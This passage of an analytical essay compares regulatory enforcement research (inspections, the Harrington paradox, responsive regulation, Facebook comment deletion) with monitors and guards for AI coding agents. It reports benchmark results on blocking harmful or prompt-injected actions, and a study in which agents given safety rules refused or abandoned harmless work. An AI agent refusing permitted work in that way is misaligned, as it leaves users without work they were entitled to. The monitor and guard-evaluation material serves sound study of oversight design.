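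Results from single regions vary widely. *DOSH Inspection Effectiveness* (2025) covers Washington State and was written by SHARP, a research programme in the department that carries out the inspections. In the year after an inspection, injury claims at fixed workplaces fell by an average of 20.6% more than at comparable workplaces without one, and the reductions were larger if the inspector had issued a citation. In Alberta, Canada, McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues found no general benefit from inspections. Relative to firms without inspections, claims fell by 28% in the second year among transport firms that had more than one inspection, but rose by 12% in the first year among construction firms.

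Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a trial in which OSHA picked workplaces at random for one of its inspection programmes, which avoids the problem of inspectors choosing whom to visit. Over the inspection year and the next three, the selected workplaces had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those not selected. Inspectors visited about 80% of the selected workplaces, which implies a reduction of about 4% for those inspected, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed statistical significance.

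An effect of 4% is far below 25%, and the randomised figure is probably closer to the truth for a routine inspection. But it averages over workplaces that received penalties and those that did not, so penalties could still matter a good deal. Their size also seems to matter. Schubert and colleagues cite several studies in which high penalties improved safety and low ones did not, which fits Ayres and Braithwaite's complaint about OSHA's tiny fines.

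### The Harrington paradox

Many firms comply even where they face only small fines, which is odd if small fines do so little. Regulators rarely inspect most firms and often cannot impose large fines, so a firm that compared the cost of complying with the expected fine would often choose to violate. Economists call this puzzle the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who offered an explanation in 1988.

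In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms into a lenient group, with rare inspections and small fines, and a strict group, with frequent inspections and larger fines. If an inspector catches a firm in the lenient group violating the rules, the regulator moves it to the strict group. A firm in the strict group that passes an inspection has some chance of moving back.

Cason and Gangadharan turned the model into a laboratory game in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. In the lenient group, a violator had a 20% chance of being inspected and fined 50, so violating cost 10 per round on average. In the strict group, the chance was 50% and the fine was 300, for an average cost of 150. In one version of the game, complying cost 200 per round in either group, so violating was cheaper in any single round, even in the strict group.

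But complying in the strict group also gives the firm a chance to leave it. Suppose a firm that passes an inspection moves back with probability 90%. Its chance of leaving in any round is then $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. As in Scholz's game, let $w$ be the weight the firm gives to the next round, here 0.9. Consider a firm that violates whenever it is in the lenient group and complies whenever it is in the strict group. Its expected total costs, starting from each group, are

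$$C_{\text{lenient}} = 10 + w\,(0.8\,C_{\text{lenient}} + 0.2\,C_{\text{strict}})$$

$$C_{\text{strict}} = 200 + w\,(0.45\,C_{\text{lenient}} + 0.55\,C_{\text{strict}})$$

Solving these gives about 599 and 877. A firm that started in the strict group and never complied would stay there and pay $150/(1-0.9) = 1500$. A firm in the strict group should therefore comply, even though complying costs more than the expected fine in every round, an effect economists call leverage.

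The regulator loses its leverage if it is slow to forgive. If a firm in the strict group has only a 10% chance of moving back after it passes an inspection, its cost of complying there rises to about 1,737, and it does better to violate and pay the fines. Permanent blacklists have the same problem in Scholz's game.

With a 90% chance of release, this firm is in the lenient group 69% of the time, and it still violates whenever it is there. Leverage gets some compliance from a firm that would otherwise never comply, but at these values it can't account for the high compliance that made the paradox interesting.

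Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students each make 61 decisions for money. The students played alone, and the researchers varied the cost of complying and the chance of release. Each cell below shows the model's predicted violation rate in the strict group, followed by the students' actual rate.

| Cost of complying | 10% chance of release | 90% chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% / 22% | 0% / 18% |
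| 200 | 100% / 49% | 0% / 37% |
| 375 | 100% / 81% | 100% / 64% |

The students violated less when release was more likely, as the theory suggests, but they did not switch as sharply as the model predicts. At a cost of 200, the higher chance of release should have eliminated violations in the strict group. It lowered them from 49% to 37% overall, and from 47% to 29% in the later sequences, when the students had more practice. Cason and Gangadharan explain the difference with a model in which people make mistakes, but fewer when a mistake costs more. Risk aversion did not help explain it.

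Evidence from real firms is more limited. Cason and Gangadharan cite Helland's finding that regulators inspected US pulp and paper mills more often for one or two quarters after discovering a violation. They also cite Eckert's study of Canadian petroleum storage sites, which found that inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly.

Harrington's regulator could add a third group, for habitual offenders, that no firm can leave. Greenberg showed in 1984 that such a group can greatly reduce violations. The result requires inspectors who never mistake a compliant firm for a violator. If they sometimes do, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the regulator has to inspect all of them in every round.

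### What other firms learn from a penalty

In Harrington's model, firms respond only to what happens to them. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, asked whether firms also respond to penalties against other firms. They chose eight serious cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced in 2000, such as a chemical company's $4.5 million penalty for releasing CFCs. They telephoned officials responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and regions. About 80% of those they contacted agreed to take part.

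Only 42% of the officials recognised the case from their own industry. 89% could remember a fine against some other company, but the median official could recall only eight fines anywhere in the country over the past year or two, whereas Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in a single year. Of those who guessed the size of the fine in the case from their industry, 68% guessed too low by about a factor of ten.

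Even so, 63% said they had at some time acted because of news of a penalty elsewhere. Most had reviewed their environmental programmes, and about a third had installed new equipment. Thornton and colleagues estimate that 10% to 20% had responded to the particular case from their industry.

In the survey, officials who could describe more examples of penalties were more likely to have acted. Each example, up to two, went with odds about 2.7 times as high. But the survey did not support the usual theory of deterrence, in which news of a penalty makes a firm comply out of fear that it is more likely to be caught and punished. Officials who knew more about enforcement did not generally see a higher risk, and those who thought detection and a fine more likely were no more likely to have acted.

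Thornton and colleagues suggest that the news mostly reaches firms that already intend to comply, and affects them in two other ways. It reminds them to check their own compliance, as when a manager who reads about a leak checks whether staff are still inspecting the company's pipes. It also reassures firms that have spent money on compliance that competitors who didn't are being punished. The second idea is close to Bowles's belief that most firms will comply if the government punishes the few that cheat. When the interviewers told officials the actual penalties, 85% considered them reasonable, and most of the others thought them too lenient.

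The survey relies on self-reports, and officials may overstate how conscientious their companies are. Conscientiousness may also lead companies to follow the news and to replace old equipment, without one causing the other. The survey is therefore better evidence against the simple fear account than for reminder and reassurance.

General deterrence can fail even inside one company. Schubert and colleagues report one study in which an OSHA inspection at one site did not necessarily make the company's other sites safer. In another study, companies that had committed violations in one US state later committed fewer there but more in other states, so they had not necessarily become more compliant overall.

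### Tests of responsive regulation

The evidence above concerns penalties in general. Fewer studies assess responsive regulation itself, and their findings disagree. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* summarises a literature review that appears in full in van der Heijden's *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020). Among more than 1,000 articles that cite Ayres and Braithwaite's book, van der Heijden found 30 that directly assessed how the approach performed, covering 24 separate cases. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference or the result depended on how regulators applied it.

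A count of eight against six is no evidence that the approach works better on average, but the cases have too little in common for the count to show that it is useless. The successes include higher sales tax revenue in Florida, energy saving by Chinese firms, and a modest improvement in respect for human rights among clothing manufacturers. Half of the successes were reported without any measure of their size, and many of the studies looked at schemes less than five years old.

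In the most direct test, *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked firms how Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, had treated them at each stage of an investigation and how they had reacted. The study tested two versions of responsive regulation. One is tit for tat, and the other draws on restorative justice, in which an offender acknowledges the harm and tries to repair it.

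Nielsen and Parker found little sign that the regulator practised tit for tat. Where it did, they found a little evidence that firms behaved better, but the firms' attitudes to compliance did not improve. With the restorative version, attitudes improved but behaviour did not change. The pyramid is supposed to improve both, so these results support it only partially at best. The strategy is also hard to judge from this study because the regulator seldom used it.

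The same survey produced a more encouraging result about reputation. Allan Fels, who chaired the ACCC from 1995 to 2003, publicised its cases aggressively, and business leaders accused him of conducting trials by media. *The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011) analysed questionnaires that 999 large businesses returned in 2004 and 2005. One group of firms saw the regulator as threatening, another saw it as unthreatening, and a third, a minority, saw it as both strong and fair.

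Firms that saw a threat managed compliance somewhat better. Firms that saw the regulator as both strong and fair did better still and had better attitudes towards the law. But Parker and Nielsen conclude that a firm's resources and management style probably matter more than its opinion of the regulator.

A survey at one point in time can't show whether a firm's view of the ACCC came before its commitment to compliance. A firm that already takes compliance seriously has less to fear from the ACCC and may find it fairer for that reason. The survey also measured how firms managed compliance, and a firm with an impressive internal programme can still fix prices. Parker and Nielsen used the same survey to examine such programmes in *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems*.

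### When strictness backfires

Some lawyers Parker interviewed before the survey thought the ACCC's toughness did harm. One said the ACCC had "positively deterred compliance" by suing companies over minor breaches to send a message to others, when it could have given those companies credit for their compliance systems.

Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, tries to identify when this kind of backlash is likely. He argues that tit for tat works best where the law matches people's own sense of right and wrong. They need to support what the law requires, accept the lawmakers' authority, and agree with how the law assigns blame. For example, a skipper might accidentally land slightly more fish than the quota allows. If the law treats this as cheating but the fishing community sees it as bad luck, a fine may turn the community against the inspectors. Gezelius bases this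 argument on theory and close observation of communities. He presents it as a hypothesis and does not measure how often sanctions backfire.

The studies that van der Heijden reviews give the idea some support. Mascini and van Wijk, who studied the Dutch food and consumer safety authority, warn of a "vicious circle of antagonism", in which tough treatment makes sceptical firms more sceptical. May and Wood, who studied inspectors' styles, found that formality can backfire past a certain threshold. Van der Heijden also notes that firms tend to see regulators as harsher than the regulators mean to be, so an inspector could cross that threshold without realising it.

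Gentle enforcement can also backfire. Yee, Tang and Lo studied environmental enforcement in China, where the rule of law is weak. According to the review, which draws on their work, firms in such places may mistake a friendly regulator for a weak one, so regulators there may need to be tough from the start.

In Schubert and colleagues' review, repeat violations became less frequent after inspections in companies with at least 250 employees but more frequent in companies with up to 20. Backlash might also explain this result. Another possible reason is that a large company usually has safety specialists who can act on an inspector's report, while the owner of a small workshop may not know how to fix the problem or be able to afford it, and so may need help more than a gentler tone.

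The evidence for penalties and the evidence of backlash mostly concern different outcomes. The workplace studies count injuries, while much of the work on backlash concerns attitudes and relationships. A fine can make a factory safer and its manager angrier, much as tit for tat in Australia seemed to affect behaviour but not attitudes. The anger matters most where the regulator rarely visits and depends on the manager's goodwill between visits.

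Gezelius also warns about unnecessary force against people who were open to persuasion, which is no argument against fining a company that has ignored repeated requests. The officials in Thornton and colleagues' survey overwhelmingly approved of penalties for serious pollution. On present evidence, backlash is a good reason to avoid heavy sanctions for small or honest mistakes, but not to give up sanctions altogether.

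### Automated comment removal at Facebook

In all these studies, human officials decided whom to sanction. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied software that makes this decision automatically, within seconds. Their data covered 412 million public comments by 1.3 million adult Facebook users in the US, from June to August 2022.

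Facebook's software gives each comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break the company's rule against violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment, so other people see it only if they change their settings to show all comments. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and sends the author a warning. Other users see no sign that the comment existed. An author who has recently broken the rules also loses the right to post for a day.

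The thresholds create something close to an experiment. A comment that scores just above the deletion threshold is almost the same as one that scores just below it, but Facebook is much more likely to delete the first. If people whose comments scored just above the threshold later behave differently from those whose comments scored just below it, the deletion is probably the cause. This is called a regression discontinuity design.

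The threshold does not settle every case, because users can report a comment that scores below it and other systems can spare one that scores above it. Let $X$ be 1 if Facebook deletes the comment and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be the number of violations that follow. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues divide the jump in $Y$ at the threshold $t$ by the jump in $X$:

$$\text{effect of deletion} = \frac{E[Y \mid \text{just above } t] - E[Y \mid \text{just below } t]}{E[X \mid \text{just above } t] - E[X \mid \text{just below } t]}$$

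Suppose crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 10% to 60% and lowers later violations by 0.05 per author. Crossing it then causes a deletion for only half of the authors, so each of those deletions prevents 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 later violations on average.

The table gives the estimated effects of a deletion. A violation here means a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

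| Who, and over what period | Change in violations | Change in all comments |
|---|---|---|
| Author, first offence, 7 days | −0.12* | −4.6* |
| Author, first offence, 28 days | −0.19* | −2.0 |
| Author, repeat offence, 7 days | −0.11* | −3.4 |
| Author, repeat offence, 28 days | −0.28* | −9.8 |
| Other people, thread of up to 20 comments | −0.88* | −7.4* |
| Other people, longer thread | +1.39 | −34.0 |

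Users whose comments fell just short of deletion averaged 0.23 violations and 13 comments over the next week. A first deletion therefore roughly halved violations and cut commenting by about a third. Some of the early improvement came from people writing less. Over 28 days, the reduction in violations persisted, but the reduction in commenting was no longer distinguishable from zero. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules without driving them away.

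The one-day suspension added no clear benefit. Repeat offenders, who received it, improved about as much as first-time offenders, who received only a warning with the deletion. But the suspension may still have helped, because someone who has already ignored one warning may be harder to deter.

Deletion also had a marked effect on other people in short threads. General deterrence can't explain this, because they never learned that anyone had been sanctioned. Removing the hostile comment probably left them less to quarrel about. In longer threads, the estimates are too imprecise to show an effect in either direction. There were fewer long threads to study, and one comment among many may matter less.

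Hiding a comment had no significant effect on its author or anyone else. Facebook sends its warning when it deletes a comment, so an author whose comment is hidden may never find out and learn from it. Facebook also hides comments at a lower score than it deletes them, and there may be less to gain from acting on these milder comments. The researchers could measure each response only at its own threshold, so they can't say whether hiding would work better on worse comments. For the same reason, they compared deletion mostly with hiding, and its effect compared with doing nothing could be larger.

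The study's main weakness is that it counts only the violations Facebook caught, so a commenter who learned to phrase threats in ways the software misses would look reformed. One of the three researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, which has an interest in showing that its moderation works. Still, the study's design is stronger than those of most of the studies of firms, because it compares people whose comments were almost identical.

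### Warnings, sanctions and the two together

A determined offender can ignore warnings for years. In one case that Thornton and colleagues used, an executive at a Denver electroplating firm let toxic metals flow into the city's sewers for ten years despite 56 warnings, until a prosecution ended in a fine and a 12-month sentence. Such an extreme case is weak evidence about ordinary firms, but the finding that inspections without penalties do not reduce injuries suggests that many ordinary firms also do little in response to advice alone.

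Facebook's first-time offenders also faced sanctions, although they formally received only a warning. Facebook removed their comment and would have barred them from posting for a day if they had offended again.

Sanctions alone also have a weak record. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime in *What Works?*. They separately analyzed laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Punitive sanctions alone had no significant deterrent effect. Regulatory policies reduced offending by companies, but not consistently across types of study. Only the combinations consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals.

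In the workplace reviews, penalties made the difference, but the fines followed inspections. The inspector had already visited the site, identified the hazard and told the managers to remove it, and might come back to check. Despite the apparent conflict, the workplace results therefore fit better with Schell-Busey and colleagues' findings on combinations of measures than with their findings on punitive sanctions.

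The review by Schell-Busey and colleagues should be read with some caution, as it has a "low" confidence rating in an evidence map from 3ie, an organisation that assesses research on public programmes. Braithwaite, whose own approach is similar to the one the review recommends, welcomed it in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) but acknowledged limits in most of the review's tests.

Other evidence favours combining help with the threat of a penalty. Schubert and colleagues describe a US study in which inspections together with advisory visits seemed to reduce workplace deaths more than inspections alone. In two other studies, managers introduced more safety measures when a consultation followed the inspection. The Australian firms that saw their regulator as both strong and fair are a weaker example of the same pattern.

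A warning backed by a credible sanction therefore has better support than either a warning or a sanction alone. The evidence is much weaker on the order in which a regulator should use them, and the pyramid's best-known rule, to begin at the base with the gentlest measures, is one of its least tested. Most of these studies compare a combination with a single measure or with nothing. They don't compare a regulator that starts gently and escalates with one that fines first and advises afterwards.

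## What too much enforcement costs

Regulators can enforce too much whether they start with advice or with fines. Enforcement is excessive when it prevents less harm than it causes through lost harmless activity, effort or goodwill. This harm takes four main forms, and an agent monitor can cause all of them.

| Cost | With a regulator | In the branch example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless activity stopped | A safe factory has to shut a production line | The monitor blocks a deletion that the user wanted |
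| Excess caution | A firm drops a lawful product because a court might object to it | The agent refuses to delete even local branches |
| Effort spent on trivial cases | Inspectors spend their visits on untidy records | The monitor reviews every command that lists files |
| Workarounds | Managers hide problems from the inspector | The user turns the monitor off |

### Harmless activity stopped

In *Going by the Book* (1982), Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan studied what they called regulatory unreasonableness. They considered a requirement unreasonable if following it would not bring the intended benefit, or would cost far more than the benefit is worth. A rule can make sense for an industry as a whole and still be unreasonable at one site. For example, requiring a railing on every raised platform prevents falls in most factories but achieves nothing on a platform that nobody climbs. Bardach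 and Kagan traced much of the problem to laws that took away inspectors' discretion to excuse cases like the unused platform, for fear that industry would capture the inspectors.

A hospital trial shows how this can happen even with a rule that experts agree on. Taking warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can cause bleeding. Brian Strom and colleagues tested a "nearly hard stop" in the software that doctors use to order drugs. It blocked the second order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. According to Penn Medicine, whose hospitals took part, clinicians in the comparison group got the existing intervention, a warning from a pharmacist.

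The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the two groups. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the hard stop and to 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the comparison group. But the hard stop also delayed needed treatment for four patients, two for each drug, by up to three days, as International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reported. None of the four came to harm. The university's review board ended the trial after about six months.

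The hard stop changed 111 orders, about 85 more than the 26 or so it would have changed if it had worked only as well as the pharmacist. That is about 21 extra changed orders for each delayed treatment. Whether the extra changes justified the delays depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled, which can't be known from a count of orders. The stop also couldn't distinguish patients who needed both drugs, as some people with HIV do. The same review board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the hard stop would so obviously work that withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical.

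Later research is more favourable to hard stops but leaves the same gap. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes a Yale team's review of 32 studies of them. Four compared hard stops with soft stops, which a clinician can override by giving a reason, and three of those favoured the hard stop. None compared how often the two kinds led to adverse events. Milder alerts can also work. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that 58 of 69 studies of prescribing alerts reported better prescribing, including all four that used alerts requiring no response. However, most of the 69 studies failed the reviewers' quality criteria, and only eight of the 13 randomised trials found a benefit.

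Agent monitors can stop a much larger share of harmless work. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts several guards on the same agent. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests and whether it still completes harmless ones. AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in what the agent reads. TS-Guard is the guard from *ToolSafe*.

| Guard | AgentHarm: harm score | AgentHarm: harmless tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed |
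|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 70.9% | 25.1% | 89.7% |
| ShieldAgent | 1.3 | 18.7% | 18.1% | 85.3% |
| TS-Guard | 5.4 | 58.4% | 6.2% | 92.8% |
| StepGuard | 3.4 | 52.8% | 1.2% | 90.7% |

On AgentHarm, ShieldAgent had the lowest harm score, but the agent completed about a quarter as many harmless tasks as it did without a guard. StepGuard's harm score was 2.1 points higher, and the agent completed almost three times as many harmless tasks as with ShieldAgent. On AgentDojo, ShieldAgent stopped fewer attacks than the other two guards, and the agent completed fewer harmless tasks with it. A guard that blocks more is therefore not always safer, because it may block the wrong actions. Zheng and colleagues built StepGuard, so the comparison may favour it, but even StepGuard lowered the agent's score on harmless tasks in AgentHarm by 18 points.

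### Interventions that ruin good runs

A false alarm can also cost more than the action it stops. Vasudev and colleagues measured this by running agents on the same tasks with and without a critic, a small model that predicted whether the run would fail. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without the critic, $r$ the share of those that it rescues, and $d$ the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

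$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

so the critic helps only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

As an agent becomes more reliable, fewer of its runs need fixing, and a critic's interventions can derail more runs that would have succeeded. The same critic can therefore help a weak agent but hurt a strong one.

The researchers tried two responses to a predicted failure. One undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, which resembles a block. The other let the action run and then warned the agent. The table gives success rates on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. The researchers measured these rates after adjusting the critic's confidence to match how often runs failed.

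| Test and agent | No critic | Undo and retry | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 36.7% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% | 7.8% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.0% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

On HotPotQA, where the agents usually succeeded, both responses lowered every agent's score, and MiniMax lost more than 25 points. On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, the effects were small and mostly positive. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen with a warning and no adjustment to the critic's confidence. That gain was statistically significant, but it came from the best of several versions.

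A pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks illustrates the formula. Qwen failed about 89% of the tasks. The critic rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes. At those rates, the critic helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of its tasks. If an agent failed half its tasks, the critic would lower its success rate by 22 percentage points.

Nearly all the damage on HotPotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. After the system undid the agent's action, the agent often dropped that answer and began an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions. When the system intervened mattered less than whether it intervened at all. In one comparison, Qwen's success rate was 57% without interventions, 51% when the critic chose the steps and 49% when the system intervened equally often at random steps.

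Better prediction wouldn't have helped much. Even if the critic had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, the gain on HotPotQA would have been 4 to 8 points. This may be because a critic can score well by recognising hard tasks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) warns that high accuracy can reflect a hard task or a weak model. In either case, undoing one action may not fix anything. The paper recommends judging an alarm by whether the response it triggers fixes the failure.

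These critics were meant to prevent failed tasks, and there is a stronger reason for a safety monitor to intervene, since saving the only copy of a colleague's work could justify ruining many runs. Claude Code's monitor also blocks harmless actions much less often than these critics intervened. But the study gives reason to doubt that a mistaken block only forces a retry. In the earlier example of a task with 500 harmless actions and a false positive rate of 0.4%, the monitor would ruin about 10% of such tasks if one false alarm in 20 ruined the run.

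Intervening can be worthwhile when the aim is to reduce computing costs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a system that cut token use by 14.6% to 20.4% by restarting unpromising runs, at a false positive rate of 5%. Restarting avoids leaving the agent with a confusing, half-corrected history, but it also discards any useful work the agent had done.

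### Caution beyond what the rule requires

Firms may also restrict themselves more than the law requires, particularly when they don't know exactly where the legal limit is. Craswell and Calfee, in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, analysed how firms respond to vague terms such as "reasonable". They assume that firms only maximise profit and are not risk-averse, so any excess caution comes from the incentives alone.

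For example, suppose a firm faces a penalty of 15 if it spends less on safety than a court later decides it should have. If everyone knows the standard is 10, the firm spends 10. Suppose instead that the court is equally likely to set the standard anywhere between 7 and 13. Within that range, each extra unit of spending cuts the chance of a penalty by one sixth, which saves 2.5 on average and costs 1. The firm therefore spends 13, although the average standard is still 10.

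In this example, moderate uncertainty makes the firm too cautious, but extreme uncertainty leads it to take no precautions at all. If the standard could be anywhere between 4 and 16, the firm would have to spend 16 to be safe, which is more than the penalty of 15, so its cheapest choice is to spend nothing and pay the penalty. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) reports that greater uncertainty leaves firms worse off when a regulator is more likely to act against larger departures from the law.

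AI agents can also become too cautious, though not necessarily for the same reason. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) describes a system that turned records of coding agents' past mistakes into 15 rules. Each rule specifies when it applies, what to avoid, any exceptions, and what to do instead. One rule is to fix a bug rather than change the test that exposed it, unless the user asked for the test to be changed. The system adds the relevant rules to the agent's instructions but doesn't block any actions, so any extra refusals come from the agent itself.

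Dai and Wang tested Claude Code on 100 tasks, running each task three times in each condition. Every task combined ordinary work with one injected step meant to cause a mistake, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file.

| Outcome | Without AgentGuard | With AgentGuard | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a standard of proper conduct | 69.0% | 26.7% | −51.7 to −33.0 |
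| Handled the injected step correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% | +28.3 to +47.0 |
| Completed all the harmless work | 49.0% | 42.0% | −17.0 to +3.0 |
| Refused or dropped harmless work | 0% | 19.3% | +12.7 to +26.7 |
| Did everything correctly | 21.7% | 35.0% | +5.3 to +21.7 |

The fall in completed harmless work, from 49% to 42%, was not statistically significant (p = 0.199). AgentGuard may still have reduced it, because the confidence interval includes a loss of 17 points, about a third of the harmless work the agent had been completing. The rise in needless refusals was highly significant. The problem is typically that an agent correctly refuses the bad step and then abandons other steps it could still have done safely.

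The agent needlessly refused work in 58 runs, but the number of runs in which it completed all the harmless work fell by only 21. Some of the 58 would probably have failed anyway, and the rules may have helped the agent finish its work in other runs. The reviewers also thought AgentGuard had caused the loss of some harmless work in 55 runs, and that it had also prevented a mistake in 29 of those.

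The reviewers found no needless refusals in the 300 runs without AgentGuard, but they could see which runs used it and may have been more alert to refusals where they expected them. A bigger limitation is that every task contained a trap. Agents spend most of their time on ordinary tasks, where there is no mistake to prevent and needless caution has no benefit. The study doesn't show how often AgentGuard makes an agent refuse work on those tasks.

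### Effort spent on trivial cases

According to the Yale team, hospital software generates an alert for 6% to 8% of all orders, and clinicians immediately dismiss up to 95% of them. Sorting through the alerts can take a doctor up to an hour a day. A doctor who reads every alert has less time for patients, just as an inspector who writes up every untidy record has less time to check for locked fire exits.

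An automated monitor uses time and tokens. StepGuard takes about 0.6 seconds and 196 tokens to check one call, which added up to 7% of the time an agent spent on an AgentDojo task. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions, only 720 left the sandbox and needed review. At StepGuard's speed, reviewing those 720 would take about seven minutes, compared with about 100 minutes for all 10,000. Skipping the other 9,280 makes sense only if the sandbox reliably contains them.

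The larger burden may be the time people spend answering prompts. Anthropic reports that people who use auto mode at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted it complete about 25% more pull requests. The company sells auto mode, and developers who choose it may already delegate more work to agents, so the mode may account for only part of the difference. Anthropic has stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the tokens the monitor uses, which removes one reason to turn it off.

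Treating trivial cases harshly can also make serious offences more attractive. The economist George Stigler made this point in his 1970 work on marginal deterrence, the extra deterrence that keeps someone who commits a small offence from committing a larger one. If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, the law gives the thief no reason to take five dollars rather than five thousand.

Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the gains from the small and the large offence, $F_1$ and $F_2$ the penalties, and $q$ the chance of getting caught, which is the same for both. An offender who weighs only these will prefer the smaller offence if

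$$F_2 - F_1 > \frac{G_2 - G_1}{q}$$

Suppose a small offence gains the offender 10, a large one gains 40, and the chance of getting caught is 50%. With a penalty of 15 for either, the small offence is worth 2.5 on average and the large one 32.5. If the penalty for the small offence stays at 15, the penalty for the large one has to exceed 75 before the offender prefers the small one. A regulator that already uses its maximum penalty on small offences can't penalise large ones more heavily.

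Agent monitors can also treat minor and serious violations alike. Codex's limit on denials, for example, counts a minor overreach and an attempted leak equally. Or suppose a monitor blocks a command to delete every shared branch, then blocks a second command that deletes only branches other people have merged and no longer need. The agent has gained nothing by narrowing its command. This can matter even if the agent doesn't fear a penalty, because it learns during the run which kinds of action are allowed. If the monitor allowed the narrower command, the agent would have a reason to be careful. No one seems to have tested whether agents respond this way.

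### Workarounds and disabled safeguards

People who can't get past a safeguard often look for a way around it. In the Yale review, three of the ten studies that reported on users' experience found that users accepted hard stops poorly and devised creative ways to avoid them. At one hospital, a hard stop required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template. They didn't record it any more often, and some stopped using the template. In another study, researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop. In a third, many doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory records. A hard stop can therefore damage the information that other safeguards depend on. Acceptance was better where designers had involved users, responded quickly to complaints and kept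 hard stops rare.

Many users of coding agents have reduced or removed their own protection. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created at least one rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules cover one harmless command, but a rule that allows every Python command allows practically everything, because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules as broad as the Python one. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who have created a rule.

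Users can also switch the checks off. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. According to Anthropic, fatigue from prompts was pushing engineers at Gusto towards bypassing the checks before the company adopted auto mode.

Trębacz and colleagues describe similar behaviour at OpenAI. Some users switch to Full Access, where the sandbox no longer blocks anything. Others write overly broad rules. For example, a sizeable minority of the company's own users allowed every command that begins with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with checks turned off. Users who keep the prompts may also approve commands they don't understand, partly because their attention falls as prompts accumulate.

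Both companies sell automated monitors and use these observations to argue for them. But the harm can be real. Users had turned prompts off in more than a quarter of the incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. That doesn't show how much riskier those users were, because the reports don't include the number of people who turned prompts off without an incident.

### Why a stricter monitor can be less safe

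A monitor protects only the sessions in which it is running. Let $m$ be the share of harmful actions that it misses and $u$ the share of harmful actions that occur in sessions where the user has turned it off. The share of all harmful actions that get through is

$$u + (1-u)\,m$$

A stricter monitor lowers $m$, but it may raise $u$ by annoying more people into turning it off. Anthropic's early tests of auto mode give realistic values for $m$: 17% with both checks and 6.6% with the fast filter alone, which produced about 20 times as many false alarms. If 5% of harmful actions occur with the two-check monitor turned off, and the fast filter's extra false alarms raise this to 25%, then 21% of all harmful actions get through with the two-check monitor and 30% with the fast filter.

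The stricter filter is safer in this example only if $u$ stays below about 16%. The values of $u$ are invented, and the share of sessions with checks off is not a good substitute for $u$. Some developers turn checks off only in a sandbox with nothing valuable in it, so those sessions may contain little harm. Others turn them off for long unattended jobs with access to live systems, where a single mistake could do serious damage.

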